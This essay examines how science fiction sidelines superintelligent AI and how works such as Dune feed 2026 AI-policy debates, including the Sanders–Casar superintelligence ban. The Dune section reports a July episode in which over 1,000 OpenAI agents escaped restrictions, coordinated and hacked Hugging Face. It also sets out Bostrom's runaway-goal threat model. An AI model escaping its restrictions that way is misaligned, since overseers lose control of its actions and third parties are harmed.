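# How science fiction keeps advanced AI out of its plots, and what that did to expectations of AI risk

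## Why stories limit their machines, and how influence can be tested

Science fiction writers have invented thousands of machines with artificial intelligence (AI) since Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) gave English the word "robot", but few of these machines can outthink the people around them. Ships' computers read out fuel levels, androids puzzle over jokes, and some civilisations outlawed thinking machines centuries before the story opens. Most of these stories have no superintelligence, an AI that exceeds the best humans in nearly every field of thought. Many AI risk researchers worry most about that kind of machine.

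The absence of advanced AI from science fiction plots is a narrative convention, which recurs because it makes plots work, whether or not it is realistic. Readers can check the conventions of detective fiction against real police, but until the 2020s most people had never used a capable AI, and much of whatever picture they had of one came from novels and films. Critics, novelists and AI researchers disagree about whether that picture changed what people expected, feared or asked governments to do.

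### One plot with a smarter machine in it

*Project Hail Mary*, a 2021 novel by Andy Weir and a film released in March 2026, shows the story problem well because Weir is known for careful science and the plot is not about AI. A microbe called astrophage is dimming the Sun. Tau Ceti is the only nearby star that has resisted it, so an international task force sends a ship there with fuel for a one-way trip. Ryland Grace, a schoolteacher and former molecular biologist, wakes on board with no memory and two dead crewmates. He meets Rocky, an alien engineer whose own star is dying. They find a microbe that eats astrophage and breed a strain that can live on Venus, which Grace sends home by probe.

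Now give the task force and the ship a machine that outthinks every character.

| Scene | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Grace works out what astrophage is | The machine gets there first, and the task force never recruits a schoolteacher |
| An explosion kills the science crew, and the task force drugs Grace and puts him aboard | The mission no longer depends on scarce human experts, so nobody needs a replacement |
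| Grace wakes with amnesia and pieces together where he is | The ship tells him |
| Grace and Rocky build a common language, starting from counting | The machine translates |
| Both nearly die collecting the predator microbe | The machine plans a safer collection, or sends a robot |
| The new strain escapes its tanks, and Grace gives up his journey home to save Rocky | The machine tests the strain against the tank walls beforehand, and nobody has to choose |

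The last row is the most damaging example. Grace's sacrifice depends on a technical mistake that a better scientist would have caught, even though it looks like a moral scene that no computer could spoil.

The blogger michael-dean-k (2026), in an essay also called *Project Hail Mary*, took the same idea further and removed the astronaut. The mission returns its results from Tau Ceti in four small automatic probes, so the blogger asks why it didn't send probes there in the first place. A probe without advanced AI could not do science when it arrived, but with advanced AI the sensible plan would be a vast fleet of autonomous probes, each working on the problem from a different angle. The blogger concedes that the resulting story would be "lame, brittle, and lifeless". The essay also argues that Grace's breakthroughs in biology, physics, programming and linguistics within weeks are believable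 only if a powerful AI is already helping him, though the plot includes no such AI.

TechnoLlama's *Why does AI in science fiction so often miss the mark*, a blog post from mid-2026, states the general rule that "a super-smart AI would break most plots". Fantasy writers limit magic for the same reason. Weir told Inverse that he loves "really cool deductive reasoning" of the Sherlock Holmes kind, and readers could not enjoy watching Grace deduce something the ship's AI had already worked out.

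The people who made *Project Hail Mary* may have weakened the ship's computer for reasons other than protecting the plot. In TheWrap's *‘Project Hail Mary’ Voice Actress Priya Kansara Explains ‘Unintelligent Artificial Intelligence’*, Kansara, who voices the computer, says the directors wanted it to sound like a last-minute recording for a ship built in a hurry. They enlarged the part during filming, partly to give Ryan Gosling, who plays Grace, someone to play off. The screenwriter, Drew Goddard, wanted the voice to keep the setting from feeling too futuristic. These reasons concern tone and performance, but a convention can protect a plot even when nobody chose it for that purpose.

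Two other explanations compete with the plot-based one. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter from an online book about machine intelligence, says fictional machines are limited because people picture non-humans as humans with some special power, and because authors cannot work out how a mind much cleverer than their own would solve a problem. The second explanation is when a story was written. Weir wrote the novel before chatbots became familiar, and TechnoLlama acknowledges that many dim fictional computers reflect the real computers of their time. A weak machine in a story is therefore poor evidence of what its author believed about real ones.

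### Four ways to keep the machine out

Writers who do think about the problem have a small stock of solutions, and each could leave a reader with a different expectation.

The bluntest device is the AI ban, a law or taboo in the fictional world that removes thinking machines from the story. In the television series *Battlestar Galactica*, humans banned AI after their robots, the Cylons, rebelled, and the ship's commander refuses even to have networked computers aboard. Viewers who took this as a forecast might conclude that AI is dangerous enough to outlaw, or that outlawing it is easy, because the hard part, getting every rival to obey, usually happens before the story begins.

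Offstage AI is a superhuman intelligence that exists in the fictional world but stays out of the main action. Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* books follow human politicians and scholars across a galaxy that seems to have no robots, while one ancient robot, R. Daneel Olivaw, secretly steers history. Vernor Vinge used the same device to write about characters with roughly human abilities in a universe that also contains far greater minds. A reader naturally learns from such stories that these minds belong to another place or a later time.

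The humanlike robot has one body, one personality and roughly human abilities. Data, the android officer in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, calculates faster than the crew but spends much of the series trying to become more like them. The novelist Zachary Mason complained in FSG Work in Progress' *What Fiction Gets Wrong About AI* (2017) that AI stories are generally either *Frankenstein*, in which the creation goes rogue, or *Pinocchio*, in which it wants to be a real boy. Mason thought a real AI would more likely be indifferent to both human emotion and political power. Even the almost all-powerful Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels have conversations that TechnoLlama finds disappointingly human. People could learn from humanlike robots to look for danger in a face and a motive, and to expect an enemy about as strong as themselves.

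In a human-centred plot, people make the decisive choices, however capable the machines are. Luke Skywalker switches off his targeting computer before firing the shot that destroys the Death Star. *Project Hail Mary* also fits this pattern. Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *Aurora* is a harder case, in which the ship's AI narrates much of the story. Robinson still said, in e-flux Conversations' *Kim Stanley Robinson on AI and the future of history*, that humans will remain "the responsible parties when it comes to history". He meant this as a view about the real future as well as a way of telling stories, and readers can't tell the two apart from the story alone.

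### Good stories as bad evidence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the worry about such lessons its best-known name, good-story bias, in *Existential Risks* (2002). The paper surveys the ways humanity might go extinct or permanently lose most of its potential, then discusses biases that might distort estimates of the odds. Much of what people hear about the future comes from fiction. Bostrom wrote that if what they watch and read shapes their sense of which futures are realistic, they will overrate the futures that make good stories, because those futures feel familiar.

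His example is a film that nobody makes, in which humankind suddenly dies out, without warning and without a successor. This may be much more likely than human heroes driving off an army of robot warriors, but it "wouldn't be much fun to watch". Someone who has often seen the heroic version but never the abrupt one may dismiss sudden extinction as far-fetched. He proposed lowering one's confidence in dramatic scenarios and raising it in dull ones. He thought this would shift probability towards the risks that are hardest to make into good stories, and might also raise the estimate of total risk.

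The bias can therefore leave a filmgoer too worried about a war with robots and too relaxed about a disaster that is over before anyone resists. Bostrom called the chance that roughly human-equivalent robots would exterminate humanity in a conventional war "extremely small", but he ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth among the causes of sudden extinction, above engineered pandemics and asteroid impacts. He also noticed a bias towards happy endings in fiction, with *Dr. Strangelove* and *On the Beach* among the exceptions. Happy endings would push people towards complacency.

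A risk intuition is a person's unreasoned sense of which dangers are likely and what they would look like. A threat model is an explicit account of what could cause harm, how it would happen, and what would stop it. Good-story bias is a claim about risk intuitions, while Bostrom's account of superintelligence is a short threat model. In his account, a programming error turns a subgoal into the machine's overriding goal. If its intellectual advantage gives it enough power, a machine told to solve a mathematical problem then converts all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The account only implies the safeguards, which are to give the machine the right goal or keep it from gaining that power. A critic can dispute any one of these steps, which is hard to do with an intuition.

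In 2002 the bias was a conjecture. Bostrom introduced it with the word "suppose", ran no experiment, and called the data on how people estimate risks ambiguous. He added that even firm evidence that people misjudge personal risks, such as drivers overrating their own safety, would not easily extend to how they judge risks to humanity.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, drew a harsher conclusion from Bostrom's example. He had named the error of drawing conclusions about the real world from statements invented and selected for a story, first in a 2003 talk, according to *Generalization From Fictional Evidence* (Nesov, Ravid and steven0461). In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) argued that correcting for particular distortions is not enough, because a story is the wrong kind of thing to correct. A novelist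 has to pick one outcome, while a forecaster can spread belief over many and say "I don't know". To illustrate this, he wrote a mock adventure whose hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20%, and a black discus from the ruins of Stonehenge with 45%.

A second part of the argument is that most of the work in prediction is narrowing down the possible answers. Suppose a question has 2<sup>100</sup> equally likely answers. Each bit of evidence halves the number remaining, so it takes 98 bits to get down to four candidates and only two more to identify the answer. Someone who opens a discussion by asking whether AIs will keep people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has picked one candidate without any of the evidence needed to single it out, so even a careful debate about it starts from an unjustified choice.

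Yudkowsky thought that people can recall a film as though it were a historical case without believing that it happened. In the *Terminator* films a military AI starts a nuclear war on August 29, 1997, and he observed that nobody who had watched them hid in a fallout shelter that day. Yet when he raised the subject of very smart AI, people asked him whether it hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, much as they might cite a war on another planet. He caught himself doing the same thing when he defended the abilities of a character in a Vinge novel by pointing out that the character had lost most of his hardware.

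*The Matrix* can also mislead people in opposite ways. Someone who treats it as a precedent expects marching robot armies and a long struggle, while someone who finds it silly may reject the whole subject and never reach the argument about an intelligence that wins without a struggle. Yudkowsky argues that both let a scriptwriter choose the question. His evidence is weaker than his reasoning. It consists mainly of conversations with people who had come to hear about AI, and he relies on research into priming, a field in which several famous results later failed to replicate.

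### Four answers and a test

From the same films and novels, people have reached four different verdicts about the effect on the public.

One view is that fiction made people too afraid of AI. TechnoLlama argues that stories of evil AI drive much of modern "doomerism", the belief that AI will probably destroy humanity, but offers no measurements. The opposite view, that people are not afraid enough, follows from Bostrom's unmade film. It also follows from the conventions of these stories, because people who have only seen machines they could beat, befriend or ban have had little practice imagining one they couldn't.

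Others think people fear the wrong thing. Walton, in *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024), looked at about a decade of mostly short fiction and found that writers still focused on sentience, love and revolt and showed little interest in how current AI systems work. Walton argues that many real harms have no humanlike counterpart, including widening inequality, automated decisions within oppressive systems, surveillance, and the loss of skills when institutions hand work to software. Describing these as an uprising hides who suffers from them. Martha Wells makes a related point about her own novels in Scientific American's *We’re Light-Years Away from True Artificial Intelligence, Says Murderbot Author Martha Wells*. The threat in them is companies that enslave robots for profit, not robots that take over. Bostrom could also say that people fear the wrong thing, but he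 would have them fear a superintelligence instead of a robot army. Walton regards debates about such scenarios as a very small part of what is known about machine learning.

The remaining answer is that fiction had little measurable effect. People know that films are invented, and they may form their views of AI from news, from work, or from using it. People's fears can also match the films they watch because those who already distrust technology choose films that suit them.

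Choosing among these verdicts takes more than pointing at a resemblance. A claim that a convention misled people has to pass four checks:

1. The convention must be present in the work. People misremember films, so the check is against the work itself.
2. People must hold the matching belief, and the match has to be specific. Fear of losing a job to software does not match a story about a robot army.
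3. The belief must be traceable to the work. An experiment that assigns some people to watch a film is strong evidence, and so is a record from the time in which a person names the film as a reason. A survey showing that fans of a genre are more fearful is weaker, and mere similarity is weakest.
4. The belief must be wrong on the evidence. A true belief can come from a bad source, and Yudkowsky's fallacy concerns the support for a conclusion, not whether the conclusion is true.

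The third check covers several kinds of influence:

- A direct cause is a work without which a person would not have formed the belief or taken the action.
- An enabling effect is fiction making a policy easier to propose, for instance by giving officials a picture that everyone recognises.
- A disabling effect is fiction making a policy look too fanciful to propose.

The same film can produce the last two in the same audience, which is one reason the political scientist Charli Carpenter's fieldwork among campaigners against autonomous weapons is useful. They also bear on a hopeful view of the genre that Walton describes as close to orthodox among scholars and then rejects. In this view, fiction lets far-fetched fears earn credibility and lets the public dismiss unfounded ones. Enabling and disabling effects would then be signs of healthy debate, but only if well-founded fears gained credibility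 and unfounded ones lost it.

*Project Hail Mary* easily passes the first check because Grace does work that a better machine would do. The film earned about $685 million at the box office, so many people saw it, but ticket sales can't show whether viewers now expect human scientists to stay indispensable in a crisis, or whether those who do got the idea from the film.

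## Dune's ban on thinking machines and its use in politics

Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965) contains the best-known AI ban in fiction. More than ten thousand years before the story opens, humans destroyed their computers, thinking machines and conscious robots in a war Herbert called the Butlerian Jihad. One commandment survives from that war: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind." In 2026 essayists quoted that line in arguments about AI policy. A man accused of attacking the home of OpenAI's chief executive that year had reportedly called himself "Butlerian Jihadist" online, and two members of Congress introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. These facts alone do not show that the novel was shaping policy.

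### What the ban does for the plot

Herbert explains the ban in less than a page. Paul Atreides, a duke's heir, has just survived a test of pain given by Gaius Helen Mohiam, a Reverend Mother of the Bene Gesserit sisterhood. She tells him that people once handed their thinking to machines, hoping to become free, but that this only "permitted other men with machines to enslave them". In an exchange that Settecase (2024) quotes at length in *Do We Need Our Own Butlerian Jihad?*, Paul answers with the commandment and Mohiam corrects it slightly, saying it should have forbidden a machine "to counterfeit a human mind". She adds that the revolt took away a crutch and forced people to develop their own abilities.

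With thinking machines banned, people do the computing. Mentats train to calculate and reason like computers, and noble families employ them as strategists. The Navigators of the Spacing Guild steer ships between the stars using a drug, the spice melange, that lets them foresee a safe route. The Bene Gesserit keep breeding records across many generations, detect lies and advise rulers.

The plot depends on these substitutes. Navigators need spice, which comes only from the desert planet Arrakis, so whoever controls Arrakis can stop interstellar travel. Paul wins the throne by threatening to destroy the supply. If a computer could plot a safe course, spice would still be valuable because it prolongs life, but destroying it would no longer strand every ship in the empire. In Herbert's later book *Heretics of Dune* (1984), engineers on the planet Ix have built a navigation machine, and the Guild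 has lost its monopoly.

Human computers also make mistakes that the plot depends on. Thufir Hawat, the Atreides family's Mentat, falls for planted evidence and suspects Paul's mother, while the real traitor, the family doctor, prepares to lower the house's defences. A machine smarter than everyone in the household would probably have caught the doctor, and Paul's father would have lived.

Popular Science's *'Dune' tried to warn us against AI* describes the ban as "a clever way to bypass dealing with distant future AI concepts", which left Herbert free to write about power, gender and social structure. Settecase also thinks Herbert introduced the Jihad to explain why his world has no robots and to set up the Mentats. Both are readers' inferences. In a 1980 essay explaining the book's origins, Herbert wrote about the messianic movements that periodically overtake societies and his belief that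 superheroes are disastrous for people.

In the same year that *Dune* was published, a magazine ran Herbert's story about a spaceship crew who build an artificial consciousness. He later expanded the story into the novel *Destination: Void*. The new mind becomes godlike and demands worship. Herbert was able to write about such a machine, so he probably left one out of *Dune* to suit the story.

### People with machines, or machines alone

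Mohiam's complaint to Paul is that some people used machines to rule others, not that the machines rebelled. Popular Science interprets the Jihad as a revolt against a class of technocrats who gained power because everyone else relied on their programs. McBryde (2026), in *The Butlerian Jihad Has Begun*, calls it "a war on technocracy, not technology". Herbert's other work gives this reading some support. In 1980 he and Max Barnard wrote *Without Me You're Nothing*, a guide to home computers for ordinary people, which he would have been unlikely to write if he thought the machines themselves were the enemy.

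McBryde's version still oversimplifies. Herbert worried mainly about the owners of machines, but he didn't think the owners were the only danger. The glossary at the back of the first novel lists conscious robots among the targets of the Jihad. In *God Emperor of Dune* (1981), the emperor Leto II explains that the rebels were fighting a "machine-attitude" as much as the machines. He also describes a threat that current AI researchers would recognise, a weapon planned on Ix that would hunt with a machine mind, improve itself and seek out everything living.

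Herbert's son Brian and Kevin J. Anderson turned the backstory into a robot war in three prequel novels published from 2002 to 2004, beginning with *Dune: The Butlerian Jihad*. In their version, a small group of ambitious humans, the Titans, use thinking machines to seize an empire, and for about a century the danger is the one Mohiam described. The Titans then give a computer network called Omnius too much autonomy, and Omnius enslaves them and rules for nine hundred years. The human revolt begins after a robot kills a captive's young son in front of her. The revolt ends with nuclear attacks on the planets Omnius controls, which also kill millions of human slaves.

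The prequels add a villain, an atrocity and a final battle, none of which appear in Mohiam's two sentences. They resemble the heroic robot war in Bostrom's account of good-story bias. Someone who knows the Jihad from the prequels could reasonably fear a computer that wants to rule, while a reader of the 1965 scene has more reason to ask who owns the computer.

The name "Butlerian Jihad" points to a third fear, that machines could take over without any tyrant directing them. Readers usually trace the name to the English writer Samuel Butler, whom the computing pioneer Alan Turing also cited. In an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, Butler argued that machines were evolving much faster than living things and would eventually rule over people, and he called for a war to the death against them. He developed the joke in *Erewhon* (1872), a satire about a country that has destroyed every machine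 in use for less than 271 years. Butler's machines take over because people keep improving them and come to depend on them, which is closer to modern arguments about losing control of AI than anything Mohiam tells Paul.

Other fictional bans have different purposes and weaknesses. Isaac Asimov left robots out of his first *Foundation* stories in the 1940s and explained their absence only in the 1980s, when he connected the stories to his robot novels. The settlers who spread across the galaxy had refused to take robots along, because worlds that relied on them had grown comfortable and stopped expanding. This resembles Mohiam's argument in *Dune* that thinking machines were a crutch, but Asimov's explanation doesn't involve slavery or war.

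The 2000s version of *Battlestar Galactica* shows a ban failing because it binds only one side. The Cylons leave after the first war, and for forty years the humans keep their law against AI research while the Cylons develop out of sight. Shortly before the Cylons return to destroy the human colonies, a famous scientist calls the law outdated on television. Herbert mostly avoided this problem by having the rebels win almost everywhere, but he notes in his glossary that Ix and another planet, Richese, escaped the worst of the Jihad and kept their machine industries.

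### From a novel to a slogan

People were using *Dune* in arguments about AI well before 2026. *Less 'Dune,' more 'Foundation'* (Pethokoukis, 2026) collects several examples. In a 2014 post, Elon Musk called the series brilliant and said that Herbert "advocates placing limits on machine intelligence". The post could be evidence that the book shaped his view, but the timing weakens it. Earlier that year, Musk had recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and warned that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, so *Dune* may have supported a view he already held.

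The journalist Michael Cuenco went further in a 2023 essay for Compact magazine headlined "We Must Declare Jihad Against A.I." Cuenco wanted a "new class truce" between everyone who stood to lose from AI, and wanted governments to make preventing human-level AI an explicit goal. Cuenco took both the title and the model of a mass movement from the Jihad. The essay's complaint that a few people will profit while most lose resembles Mohiam's, but someone could reach the same view without the novel, by watching an industry automate.

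In 2026 the phrase was linked to a crime. At about 3:40 a.m. on April 10, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Security staff put out the fire. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, and prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). According to The Decoder (2026), which credits the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, he used the name "Butlerian Jihadist" on the chat service Discord. McBryde found the same detail near the end of a Guardian article.

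Moreno-Gama had joined the Discord server of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. In December 2025 he wrote there that "it's time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would lead to a ban. PauseAI told Fortune (2026) that none of his 34 messages contained an explicit call to violence, though OPB reported that the group had flagged one as ambiguous. PauseAI said he had no role in the group. The Future of Life Institute, which also warns about advanced AI, condemned the attack.

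The username is weak evidence that the novel influenced him, because he could have chosen it after forming his views on AI. Nothing public shows which came first. According to Pethokoukis, the writings under that name warned that AI could drive humanity to extinction. Mohiam never mentions extinction, so he seems to have taken the name of the war without her reason for it. He could have met the extinction argument in many places, including the forums he had joined. McBryde reports that his parents said he was in a mental health crisis.

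A month later, people online applied the phrase to Pope Leo XIV after he issued his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. McBryde describes users of Instagram and X treating it as an anti-AI manifesto and announcing that Leo had declared the Butlerian Jihad. Nothing in McBryde's account suggests that Leo made the comparison himself. McBryde had planned to call the essay *Who Will Declare The Butlerian Jihad?* but changed the title after seeing the posts.

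Pethokoukis thinks the habit is doing harm. According to the subtitle of his October essay, AI "doomers" borrowed their script from Herbert. He proposes Asimov's *Foundation* as a better guide. In those books, the mathematician Hari Seldon predicts a series of crises in the fall of a galactic empire. Each crisis looks fatal, but larger forces are already pushing towards recovery, and the main danger is that people will act rashly out of fear. Pethokoukis sees the United States in a similar position, after two decades of slow growth that AI could help end.

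Pethokoukis's case for growth may be right, but *Foundation* can't support it. Seldon's calm is justified because Asimov decided that the equations would work. Even in the novels, they stop working when the Mule appears, a mutant whose mental powers Seldon could not have predicted, and he conquers the Foundation within a few years. Since one unexpectedly powerful mind is enough to make the plan fail, the story offers little reassurance about superintelligence. Pethokoukis replaces one fictional precedent with another, which is the error Yudkowsky described. His examples also show only that people quote *Dune*, not that their fears came from it.

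People who oppose restrictions also use the same passage. The software engineer Ian Duncan opens *Who Owns the Machines?* (2026) with Mohiam's words about men with machines. Duncan is less worried about a rogue superintelligence than about cheap AI-assisted hacking and a handful of companies that use public fear to lock everyone else out of the technology. He wants more people to have such machines, whereas Cuenco wanted fewer of them.

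### The fictional ban beside a real bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and unveiled it on September 23. It has not become law, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Pethokoukis wrote that "the novel's great prohibition has now found its way into legislation", and the bill does resemble the ban in *Dune*, at least as a headline would describe it.

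*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers any system that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second adds any system that can plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. The first is broader than the usual meaning of superintelligence, because "match" brings in human-level AI. This is close to Herbert's "likeness of a human mind", but the drafters need not have taken the comparison from his novel, because AI researchers have compared machines with people since the field began.

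| | The ban in *Dune* | The bill from Sanders and Casar |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | A machine in the likeness of a human mind | AI that matches or exceeds people across many tasks, AI able to disempower humanity, and systems with listed "precursor" traits |
| How it works | A religious taboo, after a war that destroyed the machines | A cabinet-level department monitors AI systems and supervises the destruction of any superintelligence |
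| Penalties | Herbert sets out none in Mohiam's scene | Up to 20 years in prison, and a "corporate death penalty" for organisations |
| Rivals elsewhere | The rebels have already won, though Ix and Richese kept some machinery | The US seeks treaties, works with allies and uses export controls |
| Main reason | Owners of machines enslaved other people | Companies are losing control of AI, and a few rich owners should not decide humanity's future |

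Much of the dispute about the bill concerns the precursor traits, which have no equivalent in *Dune*. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists several, including the ability to deceive humans, to modify its own functions, and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Del Schlangen points out in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that the bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits. Criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

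The first trait on the list is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors have said that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Schlangen argues that, by their own description, the bill would outlaw systems that leading companies already use. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs, but this does not address Schlangen's point about the most capable systems. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. The larger bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it.

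Mohiam and Paul don't have this argument because the forbidden machines are gone and everyone knows what they were. Butler's 271-year cutoff is closer to the problem legislators face. A ban needs a rule that an inspector can apply, and any such rule will prohibit some useful machines and allow some dangerous ones.

Sanders and Casar also have to deal with countries that American law doesn't reach. Sanders told Cappelletti that the United States and China would have to cooperate, and compared the task with the nuclear agreements between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. The proposed prison terms resemble those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The precedent they chose, arms control, has treaties, inspectors and a record of partial success. The sponsors don't share the assumption, which a reader might take from *Dune*, that a ban would be permanent once people hated the machines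 enough.

Sanders and Casar draw their stated reasons mostly from the news. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, they cite a July episode in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found a way onto the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. They also quote promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to pause work that became too dangerous, and say none of the three has taken meaningful steps to back them up. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) also connects the announcement to the July episode, in which the agents hacked another firm, Hugging Face. Sanders later compared the possible damage to Chernobyl or a global pandemic.

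Neither sponsor mentions Herbert, *Dune* or any other fiction in the September 3 release or the summary. An earlier Sanders proposal points to a different source. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) drafted a bill in March 2026 for a moratorium on new AI data centres, and the draft quoted an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. It also cited Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, who support prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly backs it. Sanders therefore had an explicit proposal for a ban from famous experts six months before the bill.

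In Britain, the non-profit campaign group ControlAI drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in Parliament, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The group warns of "extinction risk", a reason that doesn't depend on *Dune* and is again closer to the experts' warnings than to Mohiam's.

One phrase in the American release, "AI oligarchs," does sound like Mohiam, but Sanders's own career explains it better than *Dune* does, since he was attacking oligarchs and billionaires long before he took up AI. He and Casar want to stop these oligarchs from building machines that humans cannot control, and Sanders says that a handful of them should not hold the future of humanity in their hands.

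The novel thus gave a slogan to some people who write about AI, but it gave the bill's sponsors no slogan and no documented reason. Commentators connected the bill to the novel. In a September 27 podcast episode titled *Whither the Butlerian Jihad?* (CounterVortex, 2026), Bill Weinberg described Butler and Herbert as prophets of the present danger and also mentioned Sanders's proposal. Pethokoukis, who opposes the bill, joked that the connection might make people suspect they live in a simulation. If his joke persuades readers that the bill is too fanciful to consider, *Dune* will have hindered serious discussion of it.

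Science fiction could still have influenced the bill indirectly. Finn (2026), in *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence*, finds that the debate about governing AI has "curious roots in speculative fiction". Fiction could have affected the bill if it helped form the warnings of the researchers Sanders cites, but showing that would require evidence from their lives and arguments.

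### The society after the ban

McBryde's strongest complaint is that people who use the slogan forget what the Jihad led to. Ten thousand years later, an emperor and a few noble families rule a rigid class system, and the villainous Harkonnens keep slaves. Mohiam, who condemns the enslavers of the past, belongs to an order that helps maintain this hierarchy and benefits from it. McBryde describes the Jihad as a prelude "to historical stagnation" rather than liberation. In Herbert's last *Dune* novel, *Chapterhouse: Dune* (1985), a Bene Gesserit leader recognises the force behind the Jihad as "mob motivation".

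McBryde is right about the society, but it is less clear how far the ban caused it. Herbert never has a character say that feudalism arose because people gave up computers, though the plot connects the two indirectly. Without navigation machines, the Guild controls travel, and without computers, rulers depend on small schools of specialists who guard their methods. The ban ended one monopoly on thinking but allowed several others to form. Herbert could have written a democratic empire with Mentats in it, but his story has Paul seize a throne.

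Some writers leave out the oppression that followed the Jihad. *Science Fiction Tried to Warn Us about AI. Or Did It?* (World Literature Today, 2023) calls *Dune* perhaps "the only truly anti-AI science fiction story". It presents the Jihad as a hard lesson about how the makers of thinking machines become slaves, and says the novel therefore concentrates on the powers of the human mind. It never mentions the emperor or the class system. Popular Science explains the tyranny before the Jihad but not the one after it. Musk's 2014 post reduces the books to advice about limiting machines.

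Other readers noticed, including McBryde and Duncan, who gives one section of the essay the heading "Techno-feudalism by statute". All of these people write about politics or technology for an audience, and nobody has surveyed ordinary readers of *Dune* about what they remember. The omission is easy to find among people who use the book as a warning against AI, but that doesn't show that most readers make it.

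Herbert chose a feudal future because he wanted to write about dynasties, prophets and desert warfare, so neither the Jihad nor the empire is good evidence for or against banning AI. Duncan's worry about ownership needs support from facts about the real industry. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, companies would submit their plans to a federal department and need its approval before releasing advanced systems to the public. Whether that would restrain the largest companies or protect them from smaller competitors would depend on how the department wrote its rules and which companies could afford to comply.

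## Vernor Vinge and the superintelligence kept offstage

Frank Herbert removed thinking machines from *Dune* with a war. Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), a novelist who also taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, did not believe that any law or taboo would stop people from building them. He kept superhuman minds in his fictional universe but put them in places his characters could hardly reach. In 1993 he wrote an influential essay warning that such minds might soon exist. The novels and the essay grew out of a problem he had met as a young writer in the 1960s.

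### A story nobody could write

In March 1966 the magazine *Analog* published Vinge's "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee that becomes intelligent through a link to a computer. Vinge never wrote the obvious sequel, about the first human to get the same treatment, but he tried a similar story, which *Analog*'s editor, John W. Campbell, rejected. According to Vinge's 1987 collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, Campbell's letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

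Campbell said that no writer, however experienced, could write the story. An author can give a chimpanzee a human mind, but showing how an amplified human reasons requires thoughts better than any author can have.

Vinge took from the letter the practical advice that writers should keep their supermen offstage, write about them as children, or disguise them, as Campbell had done in one of his own stories. Vinge jokingly added another option, taken from a television comedy, of waiting until the superman is senile.

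Eliezer Yudkowsky later restated the lesson as "Vinge's Law", which holds that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. He allows that an author can cheat somewhat by planting a tool in an early chapter that the hero will need later, choosing only puzzles the hero can solve, and decreeing that a clever-sounding plan works. The novelist Larry Niven noticed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. These tricks can make a character quicker and luckier than the author, but they can't give the character thoughts the author couldn't follow.

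### Human-size characters

Vinge called the arrival of minds smarter than humans in every way "the singularity", and he thought people living before it could not know what the world would be like after it. In a 2003 interview for the magazine Strange Horizons, Blaschke asked him how the idea had affected science fiction. Vinge said that in hard science fiction, which tries to respect real science, readers can often see the author adding something to keep the setting intelligible. Either superhuman minds have not appeared, or something constrains them or keeps them offstage, "so you can still have a story about human-size characters".

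This frustrated Vinge. He liked stories about interstellar empires, but he now expected such empires to belong to a post-human age, and he and his readers were still human. He named two workarounds.

The first is a disaster large enough to set technology back to a level the author can describe. Vinge's novel *The Peace War* (1984) is set after war and plague have done roughly that. In *Superhuman Imagination*, an interview with the libertarian magazine Reason, he said the singularity was present in that book "but far offstage". The sequel, *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), uses a variation in which the characters sit out the singularity inside a field that stops time and emerge on an Earth that everyone else has left.

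The second workaround is the Zones of Thought, which Vinge used in *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) and its prequel. He told Blaschke that the Zones gave him "a very tunable restriction on progress".

### How the Zones limit intelligence

Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* divides the galaxy into four regions, and the laws of physics allow a different level of intelligence in each. In a *Lightspeed* interview, Vinge called this a "magical assumption" he made to get around the limits the singularity placed on writers.

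| Region, from the centre outwards | What physics allows | Who or what is there |
|---|---|---|
| Unthinking Depths | Not even human-level intelligence | Almost nothing that could think its way out |
| Slow Zone | Human minds and simple AI, but nothing faster than light | Earth, where humans evolved |
| Beyond | Faster-than-light travel and much better machines, but no superhuman minds | Millions of civilisations, and most of the plot |
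| Transcend | Superhuman intelligence | Godlike beings called Powers |

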